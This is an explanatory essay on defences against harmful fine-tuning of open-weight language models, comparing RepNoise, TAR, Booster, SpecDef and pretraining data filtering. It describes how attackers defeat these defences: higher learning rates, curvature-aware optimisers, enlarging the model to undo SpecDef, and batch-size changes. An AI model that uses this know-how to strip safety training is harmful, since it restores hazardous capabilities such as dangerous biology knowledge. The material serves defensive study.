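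This leaves a defender with three ways to slow an attacker. One is to place the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find, and noisy training can escape from them. Another is to increase the distance $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. The third is to raise the curvature of the loss. Flattening the loss lowers the curvature, which lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. On the plateau, a tenfold higher learning rate cut the attack from 40 steps to 4.

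Rosati and colleagues looked for signs of raised curvature in earlier defences, including RepNoise and TAR, and found none. The weight matrices had about the same singular values as the original model's. (A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) In runs where the defence held, training with RepNoise and two unlearning methods had reached a region where gradients were small and the loss stopped changing. They conclude that these defences probably create directions that are flat for the harmful loss in particular, while other directions stay steep, which prevents the attacker from simply raising the learning rate.

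This kind of protection is fragile. Sophia and AdaHessian, two optimisers that adjust their steps to the local curvature of the loss, often undid these defences sooner than AdamW did. The comparison didn't include Booster, but Booster's penalty also favours a flat loss on harmful data, so Booster may have the same weakness.

### SpecDef and the limit on slowing an attacker

Rosati and colleagues also built SpecDef (spectral deformation), a defence that deliberately raises curvature. It makes a few weight matrices much larger in some directions and compensates elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay the same.

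For example, suppose a model multiplies its input $x$ by two weights, $a = b = 1$. Changing them to $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$ leaves every output unchanged. But with the loss $\tfrac12(abx-y)^2$ and $x = 1$, the curvature with respect to $b$ is $a^2$, so it rises from 1 to a million. Gradient descent then diverges at any learning rate above about 0.000002, and at lower rates most other weights would barely change.

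Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging the weight matrices in this way raises a lower bound on the curvature of the whole loss, and so slows standard fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 10,000 on Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge made the model diverge at all five learning rates. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most a point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

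A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as training stays stable. In one set of harmful fine-tuning runs, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened the average run from 293 steps to 33. At least one of the three runs produced a harmful model that was still fluent.

SpecDef's more basic drawback is that it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service couldn't use it, and many people download open-weight models to train them.

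SpecDef doesn't stop an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the largest singular value in the defended model is $M$, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. If $M$ is a million, tripling the model's size reduces it to 100. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many parameters at a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times at a million and 10 times at ten million, so raising the multiplier 100-fold made the attacker's model only 2.5 times larger.

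They also prove that, for networks with standard components, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so the result covers every defence that relies on raising curvature, not only SpecDef. They consider flattening even easier to defeat.

### Knowledge the model never had

An attacker can quickly restore a behaviour when the model still has most of what the behaviour needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving out the underlying knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stronger filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

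The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text related to the hazardous topics, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Unlike Booster, filtering doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's optimiser or learning rate, because the attacker has to teach the model the missing facts.

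Rosati and colleagues compared one of these models with models defended after pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions and counted the steps it needed to answer 60% of unseen questions correctly, up to a limit of 510 steps. RMU and NPO-SAM are unlearning methods, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted NPO-SAM as SAM-unlearning.

| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
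|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached | 63 |
| TAR | not reached | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | not tested | 126 |
| SpecDef | model diverged | model diverged |

At the lowest learning rate, the four defences in the middle of the table appear to work. At the highest learning rate, TAR makes the attack take more than six times as many steps, but this adds only 56 steps.

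Data filtering withstood nearly twice as many steps as TAR, but far fewer than 10,000. At a lower learning rate, it withstood all 510 steps under the standard settings but failed after about 200 when Rosati and colleagues changed the batch size.

The two studies probably measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test. A model can learn to exploit that format without learning much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, and they removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. So some of the apparent relearning may be better guessing. The comparison is also less exact because the Deep Ignorance model was a different base model from the others.

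Filtering can't replace Booster, because the two protect different things. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Filtering also failed when the prompt supplied the missing information, as a search tool might. Adding Circuit Breaking helped with that, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information used together.

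### What a delay is worth

Even if most of these objections are right, defenders can argue that delaying an attack is useful. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the model, from security, where somebody is. An honest user doesn't search for the learning rate that does the most damage, so a defence that fails under such a search may still prevent accidents. Rosati and colleagues expect that making attacks harder and more expensive would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state.

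Requiring more fine-tuning steps does little by itself to deter attacks on open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little expense. Their own longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good data may be the bottleneck, since the dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to create. That limit applies to specialised knowledge but much less to refusals, because collections of harmful questions and answers are free to download, and very few examples can be enough to undo a model's refusal training.

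A fine-tuning service is in a better position because it can enforce its assumptions about the attacker. If the provider in the plateau example fixes the learning rate at 1 and stops every job after 20 steps, a single job starting from the original weights can't bring the harmful loss below 3.94. The step limit has to cover all of a customer's jobs combined, because a second 20-step job starting from the first one's weights would lower the loss to about 3, and two more steps would take it below 2.

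Such a cap also restricts honest customers. In Booster's tests on film reviews, accuracy was 92.66% after the smallest upload and 94.61% after the largest, which took five times as many training steps and did far more harm. On that task, a provider could avoid most of the harm by giving up about two points of accuracy. Customers with harder tasks would probably lose more accuracy.
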